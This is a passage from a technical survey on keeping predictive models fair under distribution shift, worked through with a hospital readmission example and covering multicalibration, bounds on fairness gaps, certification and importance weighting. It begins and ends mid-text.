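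The correction can violate another fairness criterion, equalized odds. Without it, patients in this group who score between 10% and 20% get no home visit, although their real risks run from 20% to 36%. Giving them visits raises the true and false positive rates in this group only, so if equalized odds held before the correction, it no longer does. To preserve it, the hospital would have to require a corrected risk of 36% for this group but only 20% for the other, and so refuse visits that would have paid for themselves.

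If the odds of the outcome grow by the same factor in every group, people with the same score still have the same risk whatever their group, but that risk no longer matches the score. The same condition preserves predictive parity. Pfohl and colleagues reach this result for training data in which inclusion depended only on the outcome, as when a hospital includes every returning patient but only half of the others. A single correction then fixes the scores for every group. If inclusion depended on the outcome together with the group or the features, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups, even with an ideal model.

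The correction also needs the new prevalence in each group, which Asiaee and Aryan estimate from target patients whose outcomes are still unknown. It is only right for the shift it assumes. Consider again the group of 300 people whose prevalence rose from 20% to 30% in three different ways:

| | Average old score | Average corrected score | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cases, same profiles | 21% | 30% | 30% |
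| More high-risk people | 30% | 41% | 30% |
| Extra cases at random | 20% | 28% | 30% |

When the only change is that the group contains more high-risk people, the old scores are still right and the correction makes them less accurate. In the last row, the corrected average is close to the real rate, but people whose risk is now 48% get a score of 53%, and people whose risk is now 21% get 16%. A hospital that knows the new prevalence should therefore compare it with the average uncorrected score before correcting the scores. If the two already agree, this correction will probably make the scores worse.

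### Calibration on many subgroups at once

Calibration within two income groups is a weak requirement. A model could meet it by giving every low-income patient a score of 20% and everyone else 10%, but the hospital couldn't use those scores to decide whom to visit within a group. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a much stricter property that requires calibration on every subgroup in a rich class. The class might contain every subgroup that a small decision tree could pick out from the patient records, an example that Okoroafor (2026) gives in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. These subgroups overlap and are too numerous to list, so the hospital can't just recalibrate them one at a time.

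A common measure of the error is the largest value, over all subgroups g in the class, of

Σᵥ | E[ 1[X ∈ g] · 1[R = v] · (v − Y) ] |

where the sum runs over the possible scores v. Multicalibration with error ε means that this value is at most ε. Because the expectation runs over the whole population, small subgroups get little protection. An ε of 0.01 limits the average miscalibration to 2 points in a subgroup that contains half the patients, but allows 50 points in one that contains 2% of them.

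The usual training method, MCBoost, starts from any existing model and fits a simple second model, the auditor, to its errors. If the auditor detects a pattern in the errors that also appears in validation data, MCBoost adjusts the scores to reduce it and then audits again. It stops when the auditor detects no pattern above a set limit. In the heart failure example, an auditor that can use the diagnosis would detect that these patients return more often than their scores predict, and MCBoost would move their scores from 0.3 towards 0.5.

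### Universal adaptability

Protecting many subgroups also protects against many covariate shifts, as Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability*. Let w(X) be a person's importance weight, which is how many times as common their features are in the target as in the source. Under covariate shift, the average error in the target is

E_target[Y − R] = E_source[w(X) · (Y − R)]

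In the heart failure example, w is 1.5 for patients with heart failure and 0.5 for the others. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.10, which is the 10 percentage points by which the score fell short. Suppose the model's average error in the source is at most α when weighted by every function in some class. If w belongs to that class, the average error in the target is also at most α, so the hospital doesn't need to know in advance which w in the class will occur.

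Statisticians normally estimate w separately for each target. They fit a propensity score σ(x), the probability that a person with features x comes from the source rather than the target, and weight the source outcomes by (1−σ)/σ. Kim and colleagues consider a class of propensity scores and a model that is multicalibrated, with error α, over all the corresponding weights. They prove that, for any target, the error of the model's estimate of the average outcome exceeds that of the best propensity estimate from the class by at most α plus a term for how badly the class fits the true shift.

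This result concerns the average over the whole target, so it needs only "multiaccuracy", a weaker property that requires the average error to be small in each weighted subgroup, but not at each score. A model could get the average right and still overstate low risks and understate high ones. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove a condition under which calibration itself carries over to the target. Let c be a function that picks out, say, low-income patients who score between 0.2 and 0.3. If the model's errors are small when weighted by every product of a possible shift and such a c, they remain small in the target when weighted by every c, up to a term for how far the true shift lies from the class. To get this guarantee, the hospital has to include combinations of shift, group and score in its class, not just the shifts.

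Both theorems assume that P(Y ∣ X) stays fixed, so neither covers a prevalence shift. In the worked example, the real rate among people scored at 20% rises to 36%, even if the score was perfectly multicalibrated before the shift. If P(X ∣ Y, A) stays fixed, one Bayes correction per group is enough to fix this, because the odds of the outcome grow by the same factor in every subgroup within the group. The corrected scores are then calibrated on all of those subgroups.

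Researchers have extended the approach to other estimates. *HappyMap* (2023) covers prediction and measures of uncertainty for target populations absent from the training data, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) covers estimates of how much a treatment helps different people.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues trained models to predict death within 15 years on one US health survey of 20,050 adults, and used them to estimate death rates in another of 19,738. The populations differed a lot: 43% of the first sample and 76% of the second were White, and death rates were 27.7% and 17.6%. The researchers compared a random forest, the same forest after MCBoost, and propensity weighting fitted separately to each group. Here are some of the errors, in percentage points, with overestimates positive:

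| | Real death rate | Random forest | After MCBoost | Propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18.7% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Black | 18.9% | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 6.0 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

MCBoost reduced the size of the error in 11 of the 12 subgroups and beat the group-specific weighting in 7, which is impressive for a model trained without data from the second survey. It still overestimated the death rate among the youngest adults by 79%. These are errors in group averages, so the experiment doesn't test whether, in each group, 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% died.

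In a harder test, Kim and colleagues used online survey data to predict who had voted in 2014, and exaggerated the difference between the source and target data in steps. A linear auditor kept the error low. An auditor built from decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but left considerable error when a logistic model had.

Ye and Li got nearly the opposite result in simulations with nonlinear subgroups and shifts, where tree auditors reduced the errors much more than linear auditors did. They suggest trees as the safer default for a hospital that doesn't know what shift to expect, but the voting experiment is a reason to doubt that advice and to try both. In Ye and Li's simulations, differences between groups barely shrank when the auditor had neither group membership nor features related to it.

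### Can the class be rich enough?

A hospital doesn't know the future shift, so it can't know whether its class contains w. It could choose a very rich class, but then it needs much more data. Collina and colleagues prove in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) that, ignoring logarithmic factors, multicalibration with error ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

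That result assumes that the number of subgroups may grow as ε shrinks. If the hospital fixes k yes-or-no attributes, they divide the patients into at most 2ᵏ cells, and the hospital can predict each cell's average. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² again, and with the number of cells, which can reach 32 for 5 attributes and over a million for 20. For classes of subgroups too large to list, Okoroafor gives a practical algorithm that needs about d/ε³ examples, where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class is. A hospital can therefore cover infinitely many subgroups with finite data if the subgroups have simple descriptions.

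This reply addresses the number of subgroups well but does little for small ones. Checking a score of 30% to within 2 points, at 95% confidence, takes about 2,000 people with that score. If a subgroup makes up 2% of patients and a tenth of its members score near 30%, the hospital needs about a million patients. The theorems avoid this difficulty only by allowing larger errors in smaller subgroups. Those errors matter more when a shift makes a small subgroup common. Ye and Li's bound shows this, because for a shift to a single subgroup it divides the error by that subgroup's share of the source population.

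With limited data, multicalibration involves a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although Kim and colleagues say there is none, since perfect predictions satisfy it. In Ye and Li's simulations, MCBoost generally made the initial model more accurate, but ordinary boosting, which aims only at accuracy, was more accurate still. Splitting the data into many small cells could raise the prediction error slightly, and stopping early helped limit this. Some models may not need extra processing to be multicalibrated. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), an ordinary model was already about as well multicalibrated as the processed ones on one dataset, though not on the others.

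A hospital that buys a model has to check it rather than train it, which can be harder. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can even approximate a given model's multicalibration error for some classes. Efficient algorithms can still train a multicalibrated model for those same classes. The difficulty comes from the number of distinct scores. One method needs 2ᵐ searches for the worst subgroup when the model has m possible scores. Ten score bands would require 1,024 searches, which a hospital could probably manage.

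### Finding miscalibrated subgroups

Knowing which subgroups have wrong scores is often more useful than having a single error figure. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree" that finds such subgroups without a list of candidates. It sorts patients by each feature, such as age, and compares the running share of all outcomes with the running share of all predicted risk. If the youngest half of patients account for 30% of the deaths but 40% of the predicted risk, the model overstates their risk relative to everyone else's. The method shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a difference chance would produce, splits the patients on the feature with the strongest evidence, and repeats the process within each part. Because it compares shares, it would miss a model that doubled everyone's risk,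 so overall calibration needs a separate check.

The tree can also account for treatment. If home visits work, the patients who get them return less often than predicted, so a good model seems to overestimate their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without the treatment. This requires the records to include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is a hard condition to meet outside a randomized trial.

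In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. When miscalibration was large enough to give the worst-affected patients a score of about 41% for a risk of 30%, the tree detected it 94% of the time. When the score was only about 33% for the same risk, the tree identified the responsible features just 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson tested the tree method on six models that predict death after a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from an international trial. All six had similar accuracy and generally good calibration overall. But one substantially underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had a longer time to treatment relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated the risk for 5,993 US patients without severe heart failure or damage to the front of the heart. Most of the subgroups the trees found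 involved three or more features, so a check by age or sex alone would have missed them.

The subgroup errors were broadly similar in patients held out from the search, but Neher and Wolfson treat them as exploratory because searching for the worst subgroups tends to exaggerate their errors. A hospital should measure the errors again on new patients before correcting for them. In this trial, the errors went in opposite directions inside and outside the US. If they are real, the model could be well calibrated across the whole trial and still predict risks that are too low at a hospital that mostly treats the kind of non-US patients whose risk it underestimated.

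## How much can unfairness grow under a bounded shift?

The results so far hold only if some part of the data stays exactly the same, such as the mix of patients within each group. In practice, most parts change at least a little. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the largest gap that a change of limited size could cause, whatever the reason for the change.

### A budget for each group

The definition of disparity starts from the joint distribution of features, outcomes and flags within each group. A function Ψ compares two groups' distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical. The disparity is the sum of Ψ over all pairs of groups. For demographic parity, Ψ is the difference in flagging rates, and for equalized odds it is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates. With two groups, the demographic parity disparity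 is simply the fairness gap. With three groups, it is the sum of three gaps. (The notation could be read as counting every pair twice, but the proofs count each pair once, and so do the figures below.)

Another function, D, measures how much P(X, Y ∣ A=a) differs between the source and the target for each group. It is zero only if nothing within the group has changed. The hospital then sets a limit on D, called a budget B, for each group. The budgets can differ because groups can face different changes. For example, if the clinic that closed mostly served low-income patients, the hospital can allow for a larger shift among them than among the rest. The sizes of the groups need no budget, since they do not affect a gap between groups.

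The worst case is the largest disparity over every target that keeps within the budgets:

v(B) = sup { disparity in the target : D_a ≤ B_a for every group a }

Nobody can search through all those populations, so the work lies in finding a simpler formula that is at least as large as v. One way is to find a maximum rate. If the disparity can never grow by more than L_a for each unit of shift in group a, then

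disparity after ≤ disparity before + Σ L_a · B_a

The general definition also covers predictive parity, but Chen and colleagues work out bounds only for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

### How far can a flagging rate move?

For demographic parity, the bound takes only a few lines. Let w(x) be the importance weight of the features x within a group, also called the density ratio. Let E stand for an average over the group's source members. Weighting the source members by w turns them into the target population, so the flagging rate in the target is E[w·Ŷ]. The average of w is always 1. The flagging rate therefore changes by

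E[w·Ŷ] − E[Ŷ] = E[w·Ŷ] − E[w]·E[Ŷ] = Cov(w, Ŷ)

A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. If the model flags a share β of the group, Ŷ is 1 with probability β and 0 otherwise, so its variance is β(1−β). The rate can thus move by at most √(β(1−β)·Var(w)). In the worst case, the two groups move in opposite directions:

gap after ≤ gap before + √(β_a(1−β_a)·Var(w_a)) + √(β_b(1−β_b)·Var(w_b))

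With a ratio variance of 0.04, a group flagged at 50% adds √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.10, and a group flagged at 10% adds √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. A gap of 40 points between these two groups could therefore grow to 56. Here is the most that one group can add, in percentage points:

| Share of the group flagged | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.04 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 25% | 4.3 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
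| 50% | 5 | 10 | 25 |

An ordinary shift can produce a variance of 0.25, as in the earlier heart failure example, where half of the patients have a weight of 1.5 and the other half have a weight of 0.5. Because the bound grows with the square root of the variance, the hospital has to reduce the variance by three quarters to halve the bound.

The worst case can happen. In the group flagged at 50%, if every flagged patient becomes 1.2 times as common and every other patient 0.8 times as common, the variance is 0.04 and the flagging rate rises to 60%, the full 10 points. But most real shifts also change the mix of patients in ways unrelated to who gets flagged, which raises the variance without moving the rate. The bound therefore gets looser with more features. Suppose a model uses 20 independent features, each with a ratio variance of 0.04. The ratios multiply, so the total variance is 1.04²⁰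 − 1, or about 1.19, and the bound for a group flagged at 50% is 55 points, more than the 50 points that rate could possibly move.

The hospital in the running example flags 28% of low-income patients and 24% of the others. With a variance of 0.04 in each group, this gap can grow from 4 percentage points to as much as 21.5.

Chen and colleagues also apply the bound to a model of applicants who respond to a lender's threshold. Applicants just below the threshold try to raise their feature value above it, and those closest to it are the most likely to succeed. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and applicants can raise their value by up to 0.1, the share above the threshold rises from 50% to 55%. The ratio variance is 0.067, so the general bound allows a change of up to 12.9 percentage points, which is valid but more than twice the actual change of 5 points. The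 paper's formula for this special case omits the square root and would allow only 1.7 points, which is less than the actual change, so a lender should use the general bound.

Chen and colleagues present the theorem as a result about covariate shift, but demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, and no step of the derivation uses P(Y ∣ X, A). The bound therefore also holds if patients with the same chart become more or less likely to return. Because demographic parity can be measured without outcomes, the hospital needs the bound only until it has the charts of its 2026 patients. It can then run the model on those charts and count the flags.

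### True positive rates

Equal opportunity is harder, because a covariate shift changes both who gets flagged and who returns. Write s(x) for the risk P(Y=1 ∣ x, A=a), which stays fixed under covariate shift. A group's true positive rate in the target is then

TPR = E[w·s·Ŷ] / E[w·s]

and both the top and the bottom of the fraction depend on w. Chen and colleagues first find the lowest and highest TPR, l and u, that each group could have within its budget. The gap between groups a and b is then at most the larger of u_a − l_b and u_b − l_a.

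In the earlier group of 300 people, the model flags the 100 with a 40% risk and not the 200 with a 10% risk, so the TPR is 67%. If the ratio variance is at most 0.04, the flagged share can range from 24% to 43%, and the TPR from 56% to 75%. Two such groups could therefore start with equal TPRs and end up 19 points apart.

That calculation is easy because the group contains only two levels of risk. For the general case, Chen and colleagues treat each possible mix of patients as a vector and define an inner product that weights every combination of features by its risk s(x). The TPR becomes a ratio of two inner products, so it depends on the angles between the mix and two fixed vectors, one of which represents the flagging rule. All the mixes within the budget lie in a ball around the source mix, and the most extreme angles within that ball give l and u. They concede that the resulting formula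 is hard to interpret. The ball also includes impossible populations, in which some types of patient have negative frequencies, so the bound can be larger than necessary.

### When prevalence changes

Under a within-group prevalence shift, which Chen and colleagues call label shift, the equalized odds gap stays fixed, so they need a bound only for demographic parity. The budget here is simply the most that prevalence could change in each group. Each point of prevalence moves the group's flagging rate by TPR − FPR points. With n groups, the bound is

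disparity after ≤ disparity before + (n−1) · Σ B_a · |TPR_a − FPR_a|

The factor n − 1 appears because each group belongs to n − 1 pairs. Suppose there are two groups, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both, and prevalence moves by at most 0.05 in each. The gap then grows by at most 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The gap grows by the full 6 points if prevalence rises in the group with the higher flagging rate and falls in the other. If prevalence rises by 5 points in both groups, both flagging rates rise by 3 points and the gap does not change. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation where prevalence responds to earlier decisions: the bound was very close when the groups' flagging rates moved in opposite directions and too high when they moved together. For a disease spreading everywhere, a hospital would do better to put plausible prevalences into the formula for the flagging rate. The bound is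 also loose for three or more groups. With three groups and the same numbers, it allows the sum of the gaps to grow by 0.18, but the sum can grow by at most 0.12.

TPR − FPR also measures accuracy, and is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that flags people at random. If prevalence can move by 5 points in each of two groups, the demographic parity gap can grow by 10 points with a perfect model, by 6 with the model above, and not at all with random flags. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and fairness guarantees that transfer.

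This seems a poor reason to choose a worse model, since even a perfect model violates demographic parity when prevalence differs between groups. Equalized odds has no such trade-off under the same shift. Where prevalence is likely to change, the bound is better read as an argument against measuring fairness by demographic parity than against accuracy.

### A test on census data

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real shifts in 1,599,229 records from the American Community Survey, which cover all 50 US states from 2014 to 2018. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten features such as age, education and occupation, and compared women with men. They tried many pairs of thresholds for each model, one for women and one for men.

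They tested shifts between states by training a model in one state and using it in another in the same year, and shifts over time by training a model on a state's 2014 data and using it on the same state's 2018 data. They used the covariate-shift bounds between states, where features had shifted more than outcomes, and the prevalence bound over time, where outcomes had shifted more than features.

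| Move | Fairness measure | How the bound did |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | Demographic parity | Useful only for some pairs of thresholds |
| Between states | Equal opportunity | Above the real disparity, and tighter for more accurate models |
| 2014 to 2018 | Demographic parity | Above the real change, but of the same order of magnitude |

The weak result in the top row fits the derivation, since with ten features the density ratio can vary widely without affecting the flags, whereas the prevalence bound allows only one number per group to vary. Neither assumption held exactly in these data, so the theorems did not guarantee that the bounds would hold, and it is encouraging that two of the three did. But the researchers had data from both populations, so the test shows only that the formulas can give sensible answers for a known shift. It does not show whether anyone in 2014 could have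 chosen a suitable budget for 2018.

### Telling the two populations apart

The variance of the density ratio can't be used to measure a shift if the target includes patients unlike any in the source, because the ratio is then infinite. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier bound that instead uses a divergence based on how well a classifier could tell the two populations apart. Each yes-or-no rule in a given class picks out some share of each population, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares for any one rule. A shift that none of these rules can detect adds nothing to the bound.

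They measure the divergence separately for each combination of group and outcome. Their version of equal opportunity compares false positive rates, so the relevant people are those without the outcome:

gap in target ≤ gap in source + ½ · divergence in group a + ½ · divergence in group b + sampling term + λ

For equalized odds, all four combinations of group and outcome have to be similar in the two populations. In both versions a small group counts as much as a large one, whereas a standard bound on overall accuracy could be low even if a small group had changed completely. λ is the best single rule's combined error on the two populations. It is zero for false positive rates, because a rule that flags nobody makes no mistakes about people without the outcome.

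The sampling term makes the bound hard to use in practice. With m people from each group in each population, it is 8·√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where d is the VC dimension of the class and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A linear rule on ten features has d = 11. At 95% confidence, the term is 1.19 with 10,000 people per sample, which is larger than any possible gap, and still 0.14 with a million. The hospital would also need to know the outcomes of some target patients to sort them into the right samples. Schumann and colleagues get more use from the bound as a guide to training. They add penalties that make source and target members of the same group harder for the model to distinguish, and report that this can improve fairness with less target data.

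### Certifying the average error

In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) also compute a worst case, but for the model's average loss instead of its fairness gap. They consider only target populations in which every group has the same prevalence, because demographic parity and equalized odds can then both hold. A model that has learned the inequalities in its training data should do badly on some of these populations, so they treat a low worst-case loss as evidence of fairness.

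They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. They divide people into subpopulations by group and outcome, which makes the problem much smaller. If only the shares of the subpopulations can change, the certificate is the solution of

maximize Σ q_ay · E_ay, subject to Σ √(p_ay · q_ay) ≥ 1 − ρ²

where p and q are the shares in the source and target, E is the average loss within a subpopulation, and ρ is the budget. Equal prevalence means that each q is a group's share times an outcome's share. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly, and the answer is exact.

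In the running example, the model misses 40% of returning patients and wrongly flags 20% of the others in both income groups, so its overall error rate in 2019 is 23%. With ρ = 0.1, the certificate is 24.9%, and the worst target is one where 24% of patients return instead of 15%. Because the error rates are the same in both groups, the increase comes entirely from more patients returning. With ρ below about 0.05, no certificate exists, because no population that close to the hospital's own has equal prevalence in the two groups.

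Under a separate proposition, if the error rate is at most ε in every combination of group and outcome, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds are at most ε in a target population where the groups have equal prevalence. A bound on the average error does not guarantee that condition. If only the shares of these combinations change, the error rate within each one stays as it was in the source, where the hospital could measure it directly.

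Kang and colleagues also allow the features within each subpopulation to shift. They then need the variance and maximum of the loss as well as its average, and the certificate is no longer exact. They tested both versions with small neural networks on six datasets, including COMPAS and law school records, and generated 30,000 equal-prevalence targets for comparison. The certificate was usually close to the worst loss among these targets when only the subpopulation shares changed, and looser but still informative when the features changed too. Limiting how unequal the group sizes could become made the certificate tighter.

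A hospital could use this to check how much its overall error rate might rise. But prevalence in its two groups is 20% and 10%, and nothing suggests they will be equal in 2026, so the certificate covers a population the hospital is unlikely to have.

### Moving patients across the threshold

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) presents a more recent audit that bounds the fairness gap itself. It measures a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far people's features would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. This distance still works when the target population contains new combinations of features. A classifier passes the audit if its gap is at most ε in every population within distance δ of the sample.

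The simplest bounded shift lets every patient's features move by up to δ. Suppose the hospital wants to know how far the TPR of low-income patients could rise above that of the others. Among patients who return to the hospital, the worst shift moves unflagged low-income patients above the threshold and flagged patients from the other group below it. Only patients within δ of the threshold can cross. If 10 of the 200 returning low-income patients and 6 of the 100 other returning patients can cross in these directions, the gap can grow by 5 + 6 = 11 percentage points. Swapping the groups gives the worst case in the opposite direction.

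In the other versions, δ limits an average, so a few patients can move a long way if the rest don't move. The audit first calculates each patient's distance from the decision boundary. It then ranks the patients by how much moving each one would widen the gap, relative to how far that patient must move, and moves them in that order until the average reaches δ. Moving one patient changes the TPR by half a percentage point for the 200 low-income patients but by a full point for the 100 others, so the audit moves the others first if the distances are equal. Once the distances are known, this takes little more time than sorting a list.

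A shift can therefore easily change the results for a small group. A simplified test limits the added unfairness to the share of all patients who are within δ of the boundary, divided by the share who are in the smaller set the hospital is comparing. If 2% of patients are that close and returning patients from the better-off group make up 5% of the total, the limit is 40 percentage points. The exact count is worth doing because it gave only 11.

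How quickly the gap can grow also depends on whether any patients are near the boundary. When moves are measured by squared distance, the possible increase is proportional to δ² if there is an empty margin around the boundary, and to δ^(2/3) if there are patients right up to it. In the second case, halving δ reduces the possible increase by only 37%. Readmission scores usually have no empty margin, so even a small budget can allow a noticeable gap.

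Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to changing anyone's group or outcome, so the share of each combination of group and outcome has to stay fixed. Their audit therefore excludes a rise in the low-income share from 50% to 80%, however large δ is. It also excludes any change in prevalence, which rules out most covariate shifts, since a group with more high-risk patients has more returns. The assumption suits shifts such as a laboratory changing its equipment and reporting slightly higher values for the same patients.

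In experiments on eight datasets, they drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records, and the measured gap varied widely on several datasets even when the model stayed the same. They also trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 applications for home-equity credit and audited each with δ = 0.01. The worst-case gap was typically larger than the gap in the full dataset, as expected.

But the full dataset is the population that the samples came from, so this experiment tests protection against sampling error, not against a shift to a later or different population. The accompanying theorem also compares the audit with the gap in the original population, so a hospital that also expects a shift needs a larger δ. The theorem requires the sample size to exceed α²/δ², where α is a constant that depends on the type of model. For 1,000 records and δ = 0.01, α would have to be below about 0.3, but the formula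 for α begins with a factor of 48. The theorem therefore does not explain the good coverage observed in the experiment.

### Where does the budget come from?

All these methods require an assumption about how far the population might shift, and the hospital cannot measure in 2019 how different its patients will be in 2026. If the assumed shift is too small, the real gap can exceed the bound, but assuming a shift large enough to be safe may make the bound too large to be useful.

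Chen and colleagues reply that predicting a shift is harder than bounding it, because prediction may require a model of how people will react to decisions, or of events that have not happened yet, while a budget requires only a limit on the size of the change. They compare the bounds to the uncertainties that scientists report with their measurements, and argue that a claim of fairness should likewise come with a statement of how robust it is. They leave deriving reasonable budgets from models of human behaviour and outside pressures to future work. This is a good defence of stating guarantees conditionally, but it does not give the hospital a value for the limit.

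The hospital can avoid part of the problem by starting from the largest demographic parity gap it would accept. Suppose that limit is 10 points and the gap is now 4. TPR − FPR is 0.4 in both groups, so under a within-group prevalence shift the gap stays within the limit as long as the changes in the two groups' prevalences add up to no more than 15 points. Staff can compare that figure with past changes in readmission rates. If they all rule out a combined change of more than 15 points, they have a guarantee for this kind of shift without having chosen an exact budget.

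This works much less well for the other measures. For a shift in features, the same limit of 10 points requires a ratio variance below about 0.005 in each group, and few doctors or managers could say whether that is realistic. A Wasserstein budget depends on the units, so a distance of 0.01 might mean a hundredth of a year of age or a hundredth of the whole age range. The hospital could estimate both quantities from two past years of records, but a density ratio over dozens of features is hard to estimate well. If the shift is mixed, only one of Chen and colleagues' bounds still applies, the demographic parity bound based on that ratio. Prevalence is the one budget that hospital staff could reasonably discuss, but its bound is valid only if the distribution of features among patients with the same outcome stays the same.

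## Can a model be trained to be fair where outcomes are unknown?

A bound on future unfairness depends on a guess about the shift, but a hospital that has already admitted some of its 2026 patients has less to guess. It knows their charts and income groups, and lacks only their outcomes, which here means whether they will be readmitted. The hospital has to wait 30 days to find out. A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and it has to decide on new loans in the meantime.

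The data then come in two parts: source people with features, group and outcome (X, A, Y), and target people with only features and group (X, A). The target data are enough to measure demographic parity. They aren't enough to measure equal opportunity, which compares the patients who return, because the hospital can't yet tell who those patients are. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) calls it "challenging, if not impossible" to learn a classifier with a guarantee from unlabelled target data alone. The missing information has to come from the source data, which requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. The usual assumption is covariate shift, where P(Y ∣ X, A) stays fixed.

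### Reweighting the patients whose outcomes are known

To estimate a group's true positive rate in the target, the hospital can count each 2019 patient w times, where w is the patient's importance weight:

TPR ≈ (sum of w over flagged patients who returned) / (sum of w over all patients who returned)

Suppose that half of the 1,000 low-income patients in 2019 had a chronic illness. Of those 500, 150 returned, and the model had flagged 105 of them. Of the other 500, 50 returned, and the model had flagged 15 of them. The TPR was 120/200, or 60%. By 2026, three quarters of low-income patients have a chronic illness, so w is 1.5 for them and 0.5 for the rest. The estimated TPR becomes (1.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 15) / (1.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 50) = 165/250, or 66%. If the other group's TPR was also 60% and has not changed, the gap is now 6 points, which the hospital can estimate without waiting for new outcomes.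 It could also train a new model with a penalty on this weighted gap.

The trouble is that a few people can end up with most of the weight. Roughly, n source patients are as informative as n / E[w²] target patients, where E is an average over the source. If a feature follows a bell curve in both populations, with the same spread but with means d standard deviations apart, E[w²] is e^(d²). For independent features these factors multiply. Here is what 10,000 source patients are then worth:

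| Shift in each feature | 1 feature | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 9,394 | 5,353 | 2,865 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 7,788 | 821 | 67 |
| 1 standard deviation | 3,679 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

A shift of half a standard deviation is modest in one feature but severe when it occurs in twenty. Estimates of true positive rates are affected most because they use only the patients who return. With ten features shifted this much, the 100 better-off patients who returned in 2019 would provide about as much information as 8 patients, and the standard error of their true positive rate would be about 17 percentage points.

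A change in spread can be worse than a change in the mean. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that for normal distributions, E[w²] is infinite once the target's standard deviation reaches about 1.41 times the source's. The source then has very few people far from the average, and those few get very large weights. In one simulation, the target was about 3.3 times as spread out as the source, and the weighted classifier was still wrong nearly half the time after 5,000 training examples. When the target was about 1.3 times as spread out, the classifier learned fairly quickly.

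Cortes and colleagues prove that learning still works when E[w²] is finite, even if the largest weight is infinite. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) explains that E[w²] is finite for two bell curves with equal spread and slightly different means, because the huge weights belong to people who are extremely rare in both populations. Rezaei and colleagues mistakenly give this as a case where E[w²] is infinite. The practical objection still holds, because a finite E[w²] can be large. For twenty features that each shift by half a standard deviation, it is 148.

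All this assumes that the hospital knows w, and estimating w is about as hard as estimating a probability density. Statisticians are still working on the case where the weights have no upper bound, for example in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

### A game over the missing outcomes

Rezaei and colleagues start from a different method, the robust classifier that Liu and Ziebart (2014) proposed in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. It treats training as a game between two players. The predictor chooses a risk for every possible chart. The adversary chooses the actual outcome rate for every chart, and tries to make the predictor's average loss in the target population as large as possible. (The loss is the log loss, −log of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened.)

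An unconstrained adversary would make every outcome a coin toss, and the predictor could do no better than predict 50% for everyone. The only constraint on the adversary's rates is therefore that they must reproduce certain totals in the source data. In the simplest version, each feature has one total, which is its sum over the patients who returned. For instance, the adversary cannot change how many of the returning patients of 2019 had heart failure, or their average age.

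In this game both players end up with the same risks:

log-odds of the outcome = (θ · x) / w

Here θ is a list of coefficients, as in logistic regression, and w is again the importance weight. Ordinary logistic regression is the case where w is 1 for everyone. When a chart is much more common in the target than in the source, w is large, so the log-odds shrink towards zero and the predicted risk moves towards 50%. For example, if θ · x is 2, the predicted risk is 88% when the chart is equally common in both populations and 55% when it is ten times as common in the target as in the source.

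Patients who are rare in the source data hardly affect the source totals, so the adversary can give them almost any outcome rate. A rate of 50% makes their outcomes hardest to predict. An importance-weighted model would instead extrapolate to these patients and make confident predictions.

Liu and Ziebart compared the methods on 50 biased samples from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, logistic regression, with or without importance weights, had a worse log loss than a model that always predicts 50%. Their robust classifier beat that baseline on all four, but Liu and Ziebart say it is not a panacea. On the remaining dataset, both versions of logistic regression predicted better, because the patterns in the source data also held in the target data.

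### Why 50% is a strange default for a rare outcome

Two kinds of patient show what the formula does if θ stays the same:

| Importance weight w | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Absent from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
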